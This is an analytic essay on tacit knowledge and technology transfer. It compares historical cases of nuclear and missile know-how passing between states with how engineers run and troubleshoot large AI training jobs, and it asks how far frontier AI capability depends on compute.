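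The team had trouble even with subjects it thought it knew. It understood the explosive parts of the bomb well, but never found a way to stop the castings from shrinking unevenly. Staff often had to invent techniques for building the firing circuits, which the women on the production line then had to practise until they worked. In November 1944, planners had expected a post-war research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone.

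The finished bomb was not an exact copy either. MacKenzie counts this as a failure to duplicate the American design, but the designs differed mainly because the British had different requirements. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon, and in 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the design because he worried about the risks of final assembly in flight. The team changed it again in 1951. These changes created problems that nobody at Los Alamos had solved, so some of the five years before the 1952 test were spent on work that even full access to the American programme could not have avoided.

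Britain and Canada also held seats on the Combined Policy Committee, the body that oversaw the wartime collaboration. Its members were in much the same position as the delegate, but the British case can't show what such a seat is worth, because Britain also had scientists inside the laboratory at the time and MacKenzie traces its bomb team's knowledge to them. Anything technical committee members picked up would have reached people who already had better sources. Canada never tried to build a bomb, so there is no later programme in which to look for the effects of its seat.

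### General physics at Dubna

In March 1956, eleven socialist countries founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, write that the Soviet Union bore half the cost and China 20 per cent. The institute had the largest particle accelerator of its type in the world, and its rules entitled every member state to its research results. Wang Ganchang, a leading Chinese nuclear physicist, worked there from September 1956 to February 1960 and was its vice-director from January 1959. China therefore had a senior post in the institute and researchers in its laboratories.

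The Chinese physicists praised the institute. Wang said that the Soviet staff told them whatever they didn't know and tried to get them equipment quickly. The theorist Zhou Guangzhao praised the open debates and how quickly the institute took up new research from abroad. His remarks appeared in the *People's Daily* in April 1957, when the alliance was close and the Communist Party, which ran the newspaper, had little reason to print complaints.

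There is some reason to believe them anyway, because the Soviet scientists had something to gain. *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019) describes how the Cold War had cut them off from foreign colleagues, while some Chinese physicists had recently trained in the West. In April 1954 the minister responsible for the nuclear industry and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, wrote to the Soviet premier to propose giving China a research reactor and other equipment. They said Chinese nuclear physics was weak overall but praised several physicists by name, including one former student of Wolfgang Pauli and one of Max Born. The laser builders Collins studied were also more willing to help visitors who could offer something in return.

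The contact at Dubna was about physics, and for several years the rest of Soviet nuclear aid also excluded weapons. Meng Gefei, who headed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics in the 1950s, told Shen that the documents the Soviets provided before October 1957 never covered nuclear weapons development. According to the memoirs of the chief Soviet adviser in China, the Chinese repeatedly said they mainly wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb, and the Soviet Union declined to respond.

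Similar training took place inside China. In May 1957 Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of Kurchatov, arrived at the Institute of Physics in Beijing with about a dozen specialists. They wrote course materials, taught Chinese staff to study enriched uranium and plutonium, and supervised experiments on a research reactor the Soviet Union had helped build. Shen and Xia report that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev came and 6,000 when he left in November 1959, although the second figure is so large that it probably includes other staff.

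Shen and Xia conclude that Dubna largely laid "the theoretical and personnel foundation" for China's nuclear weapons programme. If they are right, the Soviet Union had helped that programme a good deal before it explained anything about a bomb. The physicists who came home from Dubna had the absorptive capacity to follow a weapon designer's lecture, notice what it left out and work on the missing part. It is much less clear that China gained anything from Wang's post as vice-director. He had already worked at the institute for more than two years before taking the post, and the help he praised was help he had received as a researcher.

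### Six weeks of lectures in Beijing

Soviet policy changed in the spring of 1957, when the country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to have his scientists teach Chinese specialists how to make a nuclear weapon, according to *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* (Pantsov and Pivovarov, 2024). That October, the two governments signed an agreement under which China would also receive a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. In 1958, China set up a weapons institute in Beijing to receive and study the Soviet material, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

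The teachers came from Arzamas-16, the laboratory that designed Soviet warheads. One of them, Evgeny Negin, later described the visit in an article with Yuri Smirnov. Ichikawa relies on that article, as do Shen and Xia. The mission set out on 18 June 1958 and left China on 2 August. Victor Gavrilov taught the general physics of the bomb. Negin covered the design of the explosive charge and the principles behind it, and Nikolay Maslov used a drawing to explain the casing and the automatic devices. The Chinese also learned how the parts of a bomb fit together.

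Nikolay Pavlov, a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry, told the specialists leaving for China that the Chinese wanted to produce the bomb and "we should tell them how to do it". But their instructions allowed each specialist to lecture only on the part of the bomb he was responsible for, and only as it stood in a 1951 design. Soviet leaders turned down a proposal to share a more advanced one.

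The Chinese also had no physical model to handle. On 30 June, during the lectures, the party leadership in Moscow approved instructions for separate talks with a Chinese military delegation. The instructions forbade the Defence Ministry to demonstrate working models of atomic weapons. The promised teaching model never arrived, because Khrushchev cancelled it in June 1959 as relations with China worsened. So the audience had only words and drawings, which had not been enough for the laser builders until they saw a working machine.

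#### Two memories of the same designers

Negin and Smirnov thought that the mission had done "almost everything" by the time it went home. The lecturers believed that they had told the Chinese all they wanted to know, within the limits of what Moscow allowed and what they knew themselves. But Negin and Smirnov also wrote that "mysteries remained" for the Chinese. Chinese scientists remembered the Soviet weapon designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak", according to a history of the Chinese programme that MacKenzie quotes. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who oversaw China's missile programme, thought that the Soviet Union meant to stay well ahead and wanted China to copy outdated equipment.

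The two accounts may describe different people. The "mute monks" may have been two weapon designers, rather than the lecturers of 1958, who were among the Soviet experts who stayed in China until Moscow withdrew them all in 1960. Both accounts could also be true of the same person. A designer who delivered every lecture on his list but refused to answer questions could remember teaching a great deal to an audience that remembered his silence.

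There is good evidence that other Soviet experts in China behaved like this. A report to the party's Central Committee in 1957 said that several advisers sent to teach in China had never been told what they could disclose. Afraid of punishment, they either became passive or repeated what the Chinese had already read in the newspapers. In 1959 Aleksandr Savel'ev, a general training Chinese missile troops, asked his commander whether he could lecture on anything beyond tactical missiles. The commander told him not to answer Chinese questions at all, in case he gave away a secret by accident. Neither case involved the lecturers of 1958, but those lecturers worked under similar rules.

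If the Soviet designers did refuse questions, this was a serious loss for the Chinese. The laser builders Collins studied learned most after they had failed at something and could go back to ask about it. The Chinese heard the lectures in 1958, before they had done much of the work, and the Soviet designers had gone home by the time the Chinese ran into most of their difficulties.

Both sides also had a reason to slant their accounts. China's official history says that Soviet help was incomplete and that the country built the bomb by its own efforts, and Negin was responding to that claim. Ichikawa found one point that can be checked. Negin and Smirnov say that the Soviet Union supplied machines for enriching uranium. The official history doesn't explicitly describe these machines, but one of its photographs shows apparatus very like the Soviet model, so it seems to understate the help China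 received with equipment. There is no similar evidence for what the designers said in the lecture room.

#### What China could do afterwards

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over six years after the lectures. How much of that time a fuller briefing would have saved depends on what was holding the programme back. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018), Chinese engineers tested their device without its uranium core in November 1963, and the enrichment plant at Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. Since the uranium came after the trial, a perfect briefing in 1958 might have given China a working design years earlier without bringing the bomb test forward much. But the designers may have planned their work around the plant's timetable, in which case the dates don't show how fast they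 could have gone.

The equipment the Soviet Union delivered also helped determine which kind of bomb China built first. When Soviet aid stopped, the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was largely complete, but builders had done little more on the plutonium reactor than dig the hole and pour its concrete base. An account published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials says that China then decided to concentrate on uranium to save time.

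Historians disagree about how much China depended on this help. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* concludes that China did not depend on Soviet aid, citing two Chinese scholars, Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, who found that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviet Union pulled out. But that conclusion does not follow, since by then China already had the trained staff and most of an enrichment plant. Shen and Xia more plausibly argue that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but came too late to stop it.

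The lectures were not China's only source on weapon design. Before the last two designers left in 1960, they shredded their data on implosion, the method of setting off the bomb, but the Chinese could still read the remains and found them useful. The museum's account also says that Qian Sanqiang, a leader of the Chinese programme, spent part of the summer of 1959 in East Germany going over the American plutonium bomb with Fuchs, who had settled there. That claim comes from a single book. If it is true, China had an expert who could answer questions without asking Moscow first.

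### Learning to fire a missile

Soviet missile training for China in the same years was very different. In December 1957 the Soviet Union sent two trainloads of R-2 missiles and equipment, along with 103 specialists who were to teach for three months. The R-2 was an improved version of the German V-2, and the Soviet army had already retired it. Shen and Xia write that 533 apprentices and 150 probationary trainees worked in 23 groups, at first with one-to-one instruction from Soviet officers and soldiers. After three months the Chinese ran the training themselves, and by late July 1958 they had 1,357 people who could operate the missile.

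That December, 464 people began training on anti-aircraft missiles. They passed their live firing tests by April 1959, and in October one battalion shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft over Beijing. The commander of the Chinese air force later said his men had fought exactly as the Soviet advisers had taught them.

The host and recipient were the same as for the bomb lectures, but the results came much faster and were easier to see. The trainees worked with real missiles, and someone was there to correct their mistakes. However, they were learning to operate a machine that already worked, which is easier than learning to design and build one. A delegate who hears how engineers run a training job also needs their skill in building the model, so the soldiers' success is only partly encouraging for a state that hopes to learn from visits. The training does show how much practice the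 Soviet Union thought soldiers needed even to operate the equipment.

### Yes-or-no answers for France

France had the least contact of all but was far better prepared than China had been in 1958. By 1970 it had tested both an atomic and a hydrogen bomb. American governments had refused to help its programme. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* attributes this partly to quarrels over the Western alliance and partly to fear that French weapons might start an arms race in Western Europe or even a nuclear war. President Richard Nixon was less worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and decided to help in secret.

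The United States secretly shared information with France about ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons technology and weapons safety. This became public in 1989, when the political scientist Richard Ullman published an article in *Foreign Policy* based on interviews with more than 100 former officials. Ullman dated the start of the programme to 1973. *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011) presents declassified documents showing that it began earlier, in 1970–71 according to the History News Network.

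American law stood in the way of direct help with the weapons themselves, so American officials used a method they called negative guidance. According to Space Daily, they told the French whether French projects were headed in the right direction. The History News Network compares this to twenty questions, a game in which one player identifies something from yes-or-no answers alone. Evidence from both countries firmly establishes that the method existed. WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, French president from 1974 to 1981, mentioned it in his 1991 memoirs, and that the American documents confirm it.

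A few answers of this kind can save a laboratory years of testing. Suppose it has sixteen possible designs, only one of which works, and each takes six months to test. Testing them one at a time in random order would take 8.5 tests on average, or a little over four years. Now suppose the laboratory can question an expert who knows which design works. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out half of the remaining designs, so four answers are enough to identify the right one. In general, *k* yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility among 2^*k*.

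The laboratory has to do most of the work itself. Someone must think of the sixteen designs and understand them well enough to find a question that splits them in half. If the right design is not on the list, the answers will only show that every design on it is wrong. Once the laboratory has found the right design, it still has to build it. Such answers could help French weapon designers, who were already searching, but a state with no programme of its own would hardly know what to ask.

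The Americans could not be sure that their staff gave only yes-or-no answers. According to a passage about Ullman's interviews, reproduced by the blogger Pete (2020), officials admitted that once American scientists and engineers had permission to talk, nobody really knew what they told their French colleagues "over lunch and dinner". The White House may therefore not have controlled how much guidance France received, although this does not show that anyone said too much. Rules about what to say in a meeting are hard to enforce when specialists from both sides also eat together, and supervisors without the specialists' training may not recognise a valuable hint. The organisers of the Nth Country Experiment had insisted on written questions and answers for this reason.

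It is unclear what American help enabled France to do. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reports that the French Defence Ministry confirmed receiving technical help from the United States but denied that France's forces depended on "foreign technologies". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reports that the American government insisted the cooperation was lawful and not covert. Both governments were replying to an embarrassing article. France also received ordinary information through the same programme, so even a clear improvement in its weapons would not show what the yes-or-no answers had contributed.

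### Why the cases cannot isolate the effect of contact

| Case | Who had access, to what and for how long | What the host withheld | What the recipient did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mission to Los Alamos | More than twenty scientists, who did the laboratory's own work until collaboration ended in 1946 | The written records | Wrote a manual from memory; began a bomb project in 1947 and tested in 1952 |
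| Dubna | Chinese physicists, who did research in nuclear physics from 1956 | Weapons know-how | Had trained physicists available for its bomb programme |
| Lectures in Beijing | Chinese specialists, who heard Soviet designers for about six weeks in 1958 | Designs later than 1951 and any model of the bomb | Tested a uranium bomb in 1964 |
| Missile training in China | Over a thousand soldiers, who practised on real missiles for months in 1958 and 1959 | The newest missiles | Operated the missiles without help and shot down an aircraft |
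| Negative guidance to France | French weapon specialists, who had their own projects assessed from the early 1970s | Direct explanations of weapon design | Unknown |

The cases in the table give some support to the idea that deeper contact taught more, since the British knew most about the work they had done themselves, and the missile crews learned by practising. But the recipients had different aims and started from different levels. France needed the least contact because it already had a working programme, and China's physicists got more from Dubna because some of them had trained in the West. With only five cases and at least as many differences between them, nobody can work out how much of the result was due to contact.

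The cases lack a control, which would be a similar state that did similar work at the same time without the contact. The closest is the comparison between Britain and France. Their economies were roughly similar in size, and each took five years from starting its programme to testing an atomic bomb, though only Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie notes that a few French scientists had taken part in the wartime project, but they worked on producing fissile material, not on designing weapons. On this comparison, the British mission appears to have saved no time.

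That conclusion would be too strong, because France started eight years later. By then scientists had published more of the relevant physics, and Britain's test had encouraged the French. These advantages may have made up for the experience France lacked. Without the mission, Britain might have taken seven or eight years, so the two dates don't show whether the mission saved several years or none.

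Hosts also chose whom to help and how much. The United States gave Britain's scientists real work during the war because it wanted a bomb quickly, and it began to help France only after France had built its own weapons. The Soviet Union began helping China generously when Khrushchev needed Mao's support in Soviet domestic politics, and stopped when Khrushchev no longer trusted Mao. So the depth of contact depended on how useful or dangerous the recipient already seemed, and that would have affected the recipient's progress even without the contact.

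Finally, most of the evidence about what people passed on to each other comes from those people or their governments. Britain's manual is better evidence than their recollections and statements, because the British wrote it to build a bomb and soon found out where it was wrong.

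## Which parts of running a large AI training job are not written down?

Engineers who train AI models leave better records than the bomb designers did. Their software logs every step of a training run, and several teams have published their logs with accounts of what went wrong. For each stage of the work, these records help separate what is public, what companies have written down but keep secret, and what engineers decide by judgement.

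The fullest accounts of large training jobs come from open projects, which publish their data, code and weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases weights and detailed reports but not its data. The American companies with the strongest models publish much less, so some of what follows about them is inference.

A language model learns by predicting text. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feed it to the model in batches. At each training step, the model predicts each next token in the batch. The software then calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. A model's size is its number of weights, so a 3B model has three billion.

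### Choosing and mixing the data

A team first decides what share of the text should come from web pages, code, mathematics and other sources. Some teams publish this mixture in full. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists every source in the 100 billion tokens its team used for a second stage of training, including a set of synthetic maths problems that makes up 0.24 per cent. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released its pretraining data, and the code that produced it, alongside its report *K2-Horizon* (2026).

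*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model's training data, more than 32 trillion tokens, only by broad categories such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents. The exact proportions are withheld rather than tacit knowledge, because DeepSeek's software needs them to put each batch together, so the company must have them on file.

How a team arrives at good proportions is harder to write down. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3B model. Published research recommended that code make up a quarter of the data. When the team tried this, scores on English tests fell, so it settled on 10 per cent. In earlier projects it had tried automatic methods for choosing the mixture, but they did no better than careful tests by hand. The company recommends saving the best data for the end of training and changing the mixture when a skill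 stops improving, but says there is no universal rule for when to switch.

Some of this advice is already taught in class. Lecture slides in Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) teach students to draw every batch from a fixed mixture of datasets instead of training on one dataset after another. An engineer might once have learned this only from a colleague or a failed run.

### Small experiments and what they predict

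Teams test most choices on a small scale first. In an ablation, engineers change one thing in a short training run and compare the result with an unchanged run. Hugging Face's standard test trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight chips. The final run used 11 trillion tokens and took nearly a month on 384 chips.

Each of these tests uses little compute, but Hugging Face ran more than a hundred of them. Ablations and debugging took 161,280 chip-hours, 58 per cent as many as the main run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, not for the runs that produce finished models.

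Results are easy to write down and can be very short. *Selected Experiment Reports*, from the open research project Marin, says of one technique: "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." A reader who trusts this result can skip the experiment. A company can just as easily keep a list of such results to itself.

It is harder to know whether a result will hold at full scale. Hugging Face's rule is that a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out, but one that helps needs a longer test. Su (2025), who worked on the Kimi models at the Chinese company Moonshot, describes using Muon, an optimizer, which calculates how to change a model's weights at each step. Muon worked on a model with 16 billion weights, but in models with hundreds of billions, some internal values grew out of control and the team had to invent a fix.

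Even complete results can leave a decision open. The K2 team first planned to train its largest model with 67 million tokens per batch, close to the figure DeepSeek had published for an earlier model. It then tried smaller batches on three small models. Halving the batch lowered the training loss by 2.7, 5.1 and 3.4 per cent. On text the models had not trained on, two improved by only 1.1 and 0.4 per cent, and the third did slightly worse. The team halved the batch anyway, but another team could have kept the original plan based on the same results.

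### Setting the hyperparameters

Batch size is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose, unlike the weights, which the model learns. The learning rate, another hyperparameter, controls how far each step changes the weights. If it is too high, the loss can shoot up and never recover, and if it is too low, the team wastes weeks of computing.

In its small experiments the K2 team found that the best learning rate, η, fell roughly with the square root of the model's size:

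η ∝ 1/√N

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, excluding those that only convert tokens to and from numbers. A model four times as large should therefore have half the learning rate. The team used 8 × 10⁻⁴ for its 0.9B model. The rule gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 32B model, and the team chose 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

DeepSeek also publishes its settings. For its largest V4 model, the learning rate peaked at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and ended at a tenth of that. A newcomer can copy these figures without talking to anyone. Copying them is fairly safe because, according to Hugging Face, DeepSeek found in experiments that a wide range of settings works almost equally well.

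A published training setting may come without the reasons for it. Hugging Face notes that DeepSeek changed how the learning rate falls during training in two successive models, and that its reports include no experiments comparing the schedules. A reader can copy the latest schedule but doesn't know when it would be a bad choice.

Teams make some choices because of risks that no short experiment can measure. In Hugging Face's tests, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ did slightly better than 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the team chose the lower rate because it thought the higher one was more likely to cause trouble over a month-long run. Engineers can write that reasoning in a sentence, but they need experience of long runs to judge how much risk a small gain is worth.

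### Keeping thousands of chips working together

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many chips that constantly exchange results. If one fails, the whole run may stop. Teams therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other information needed to resume training.

Restarting a run used to take a lot of human attention. Meta's engineers kept a logbook while training OPT-175B on 992 chips, and the company's 2022 report records at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, trained on about 16,000 chips, records 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, and software handled the rest.

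Small teams now have similar tools. Marin started training a 32B model in 2025 on chips that the provider could take back at any time. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that recovery was "nearly automatic" and that the team spent most of its time on other work. The K2 team has released its own training software. A newcomer can now download software that does much of what engineers once had to learn by practice, just as machines replaced the "golden hands" of early PCR technicians.

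Software helps less with faults that do not stop the run. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 for a trillion tokens before test scores showed it was doing worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. The loss had looked normal. The engineers had split the model between pairs of chips, and a bug that took a few lines to fix had given both chips in each pair the same random starting numbers instead of different ones.

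They found the cause within a day, because they had saved checkpoints of the older model for comparison and had already tested almost everything else. Anyone can now copy the corrected code. But a newcomer with a different bug and no older model may not notice that anything is wrong.

Another fault in the same project shows how experience helps. Soon after launch, processing speed fell sharply. The team blamed the hardware, then found that its storage system was removing training data from fast disks. It fixed that, but the speed kept dropping. The cause was the program that fed data to the chips, so the team replaced it with one from an earlier project. The loss then became noisier. This reminded the engineers of a bug from several years before, when the software had not shuffled the text properly, and they found the same fault again. Outsiders could not have looked up that earlier bug until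 the team published the playbook.

### A loss spike at Marin

Many loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss, pass within a few steps and do no lasting harm. Marin trained its 32B model with a recipe that had worked well on its 8B model, but saw many more spikes. When Marin showed the loss curve in public, some people said the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said it was probably fine. The loss recovered quickly each time, so the team kept going and added safeguards.

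At about step 80,000 the loss jumped and did not return to its earlier level. In Marin's account from the time, the writer called this a "Bad Spike" and added, "I dunno why." By then the team had tried three remedies, and it went on to try three more.

| Training step | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Tightened the limit on the gradient, the calculation that tells the software how to change the weights | Spikes continued |
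| About 72,200 | Shrank any update to the weights that was far larger than recent ones | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skipped unusually large updates entirely, after a tip from Luca Soldaini | Spikes continued |
| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuilt the optimizer's stored history from the last good checkpoint | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Restart from 80,000 | Switched to the Muon optimizer | Looked good at first, then the loss began to climb |
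| Restart from 80,000 | Added QK-Norm | Spikes stopped |

QK-Norm changes attention, the part of the model that works out how much each earlier token matters for predicting the next one. Attention does this by comparing sets of numbers called queries and keys, and QK-Norm rescales them first so that very large values cannot dominate. The team added it to the existing model, kept the weights from step 80,000 and raised the learning rate gradually from a low value. The loss was higher at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps.

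A newcomer could repeat this repair from the written record, because Marin published the settings, step numbers and failed attempts, and QK-Norm is a standard technique. But Marin's engineers had also read about QK-Norm before they began. They left it out because their 8B model and a trial 70B model had been stable without it, and because Meta seemed to have trained larger models that way. They misjudged whether the written advice applied to their run, and later called their decision hubris.

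Readers can't learn from the record how to tell a harmless spike from a serious one before the damage is done, and experienced people had disagreed about that too. The run was also not a controlled experiment. The team had accidentally switched off one safeguard for several thousand steps before the bad spike, which may have made things worse. QK-Norm probably fixed the problem, because the spikes did not return in the next 80,000 steps, though the Marin team thinks better hyperparameters might have made it unnecessary.

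### Repairs that nobody can fully explain

The K2 team had similar trouble with its largest model, which has 375 billion weights. The team's software checked the loss every half hour and restarted the run from a checkpoint if the loss stayed too high. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again in nearly the same place. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and the loss spiked there in five of them. Engineers then restarted the run from step 196,000, and this time it got past the trouble spot.

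A little later, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times without getting through, until it was taken back another 500 steps. The K2 team had chosen not to program the software to break out of such loops, because it wanted an engineer to decide how far to go back. A visitor therefore couldn't learn from the monitoring code how the engineer would make that decision.

DeepSeek found that rolling back training did not stop spikes from recurring in its V4 models. It traced the spikes to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Using slightly older weights to choose those parts helped, as did capping the extreme values. DeepSeek published both remedies but said that why they work "remains an open question".

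Engineers may not know what causes loss spikes, so the lack of a written explanation is not necessarily a sign of tacit knowledge. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) points out that teams have several ways to steady a run but have not necessarily found the cause. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism in large runs as an open problem. A delegate could learn from engineers which remedy worked, even if they can't explain why, just as laser builders could use banister rail without a theory of electrodes.

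Some teams now avoid most of the trouble. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single isolated spike in the whole run, and attributes this to detailed monitoring and the changes the team made in response. If such methods spread, training will depend less on engineers who have rescued a failing run.

### Reinforcement learning and its environments

After pretraining, teams use reinforcement learning to improve the model by trial and error. The model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a search engine, a simulated customer or an isolated computer where it can run code. A program called a verifier scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

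For its largest model, the K2 team trained five specialist models this way, in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, and then combined their weights into a single model. The team released the software. DeepSeek also trained specialists. It named the algorithm in its report and wrote that the settings stayed close to those in earlier papers. For tasks without a clear right answer, DeepSeek wrote scoring guides and used the model itself as the judge.

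The environments, tasks and scoring guides are written down, because a computer has to read them. A company can therefore publish its algorithm but withhold most of the work that made it effective.

Judgement matters more in deciding what to train, and in what order. When the K2 team applied its maths training to a late checkpoint of its 0.9B model, the model's outputs lost their variety, so the team alternated between maths and coding instead. With two larger models, it got better coding specialists by starting from a checkpoint already trained on maths. The team found both orders by trying them, and a team with a different model may have to search again.

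### Deciding whether a test score is right

Engineers judge progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. The popular ones are public, and several teams publish the code that runs them. But a surprising score may come from a fault in the model, the data or the test.

Marin's 32B model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Someone had to find this suspicious enough to investigate before the engineers could discover that the test questions had accidentally got into the training data. Such leaks normally raise scores, but the leaked copies used a different format, and the model had learned that format so closely that it did badly on questions in the usual one.

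In other cases it is better to wait. At one checkpoint, the K2 team's 3.7B model had dropped about 28 points on one benchmark and 15 on another, although the loss looked normal. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. At Hugging Face, disappointing scores with a normal loss were the only sign of a fault serious enough to restart the run. The signs were similar, so an engineer needs to know what else to check before deciding whether to wait.

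### When to restart, and how teams organise for failure

Hugging Face threw away its first trillion tokens of training because its model had started with badly chosen weights and was on course only to match the older model, at almost twice the cost. Marin kept the weights from its first 2.7 trillion tokens, about 42 per cent of the 6.4 trillion it eventually used, because it thought most of what the model had learned was still useful. Both teams explained these decisions. Later, Marin discarded and reran a final phase of about a trillion tokens because of the leaked test questions and poor shuffling.

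The decision to stop can be much simpler. Hugging Face had its chips for about a month, which was enough time to train on 11 trillion tokens. It advises teams to set a deadline for experiments too, because there is always another setting to try. A board would see much of this in budgets and schedules, but it would not learn from them why the engineers think a flawed run is worth saving.

In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who has led post-training work at the research institute Ai2, advises managers to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them. He recommends small core teams, ideally in one room, and warns against letting information stay with a few people. He thinks it is in many ways inevitable that the best employees hold a great deal of know-how, but that this is worth trying to reduce. He also says that managing "yolo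 runs", in which a team makes a large bet without testing every part of it first, is a coveted skill, and that people who have it are reluctant to share it.

Lambert based this partly on private conversations with leaders of frontier companies, so outsiders cannot check it. Hugging Face independently reaches a similar view from its own projects. It calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year. It also estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. If so, very few people may hold the know-how that remains unwritten.

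### How much of the work is tacit

The table sorts each step by its best public record. The third column is partly inference, because companies rarely list what they withhold. But most of its items are files that the work produces or requires.

| Step | Published by at least one team | Written down but often withheld | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Full mixtures and the code that prepared them | The exact mixtures of leading models | Which sources to test and when to change the mixture |
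| Small experiments | Methods and many results | Most company results, including failures | Which tests to run and whether a result will hold at full scale |
| Hyperparameters | Exact values and rules for scaling them | Tests behind the chosen values | How much risk to accept for a small gain |
| Running the chips | Training software and restart tools | Companies' own software and fault records | When to suspect a fault although the run looks normal |
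| Instabilities | Remedies and complete loss curves | Internal logs | Whether a spike matters and how far to go back |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithms, software and some tasks | Most environments and scoring guides | What to train, and in what order |
| Evaluation | Benchmarks and the code to run them | Private tests | Whether a strange score is a fault or noise |
| Stopping or restarting | Accounts of past decisions | Budgets and plans | Whether a flawed run is worth saving |

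Most of the last column looks like relational tacit knowledge, the kind people could tell but haven't. Hugging Face and Marin were able to explain a great deal about their choices once they decided to. Almost none of the column is somatic, since nobody trains a model by feel the way Checkhov greased a thread. It is harder to explain how to tell which of many sensible rules applies to a given run. Marin's mistake with QK-Norm suggests that even people with the right rule and plenty of practice can get this wrong.

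Copying works much better for software than it did for weapons. British engineers remembered the parts of the American bomb but not how to make many of them. A team that downloads training code gets every detail, including any that the people who wrote it never noticed, as if a laser builder could copy the short wire without knowing it mattered. Exact copying also spreads mistakes. For example, Marin's leaked test questions came with a dataset it had reused.

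Failure also wastes less in AI training than in bomb testing, because a training run can usually resume from a checkpoint, while a bomb that fails in a test has used up its fissile material. The K2 team went back to an earlier checkpoint forty times while pretraining its largest model, so its engineers had many chances to learn within one run.

Full-scale practice is still scarce. Lambert writes that pretraining teams get only a few big runs a year, and Moonshot's trouble with Muon appeared only when the company moved to far larger models. A state that trained only small models could keep its engineers in practice at most of these steps, but they would not see the faults that first appear at full scale.

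## How much of frontier AI capability depends on tacit knowledge?

Engineers use judgement at almost every step of a training run, but we can't infer from this how much worse their models would be without it. A direct test would give two teams the same chips, data and written methods, put people who had trained large models before on only one team, and compare the results. Nobody appears to have tried this at frontier scale, where a run costs too much to repeat for an experiment.

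The evidence is therefore indirect. Statistical comparisons of many models show how much they differ after controlling for compute. The time followers take to match a leading model roughly indicates how well private knowledge protects the leader. Individual companies' successes and failures show what money and chips could achieve, and pay shows how much companies value experienced people. All four kinds of evidence reflect withheld methods as well as tacit knowledge.

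### What compute explains

The most systematic evidence for the importance of compute comes from MIT. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects, and split each score into parts:

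ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + compute + release period + company + remainder

Here p is the share of questions the model gets right. The release period represents methods that the whole field had adopted by then. The company term, or "secret sauce", is the performance one developer consistently gets that others don't get from the same compute, and the remainder is specific to each model. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, which would take a model from 50 to about 69 per cent of questions right.

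Compute accounts for most of the performance of frontier models. In the data Mertens and colleagues studied, the best model in the first year was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They attribute 77 per cent of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. Training compute for the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over that period. They conclude that no company or country is likely to lead for long without better access to chips.

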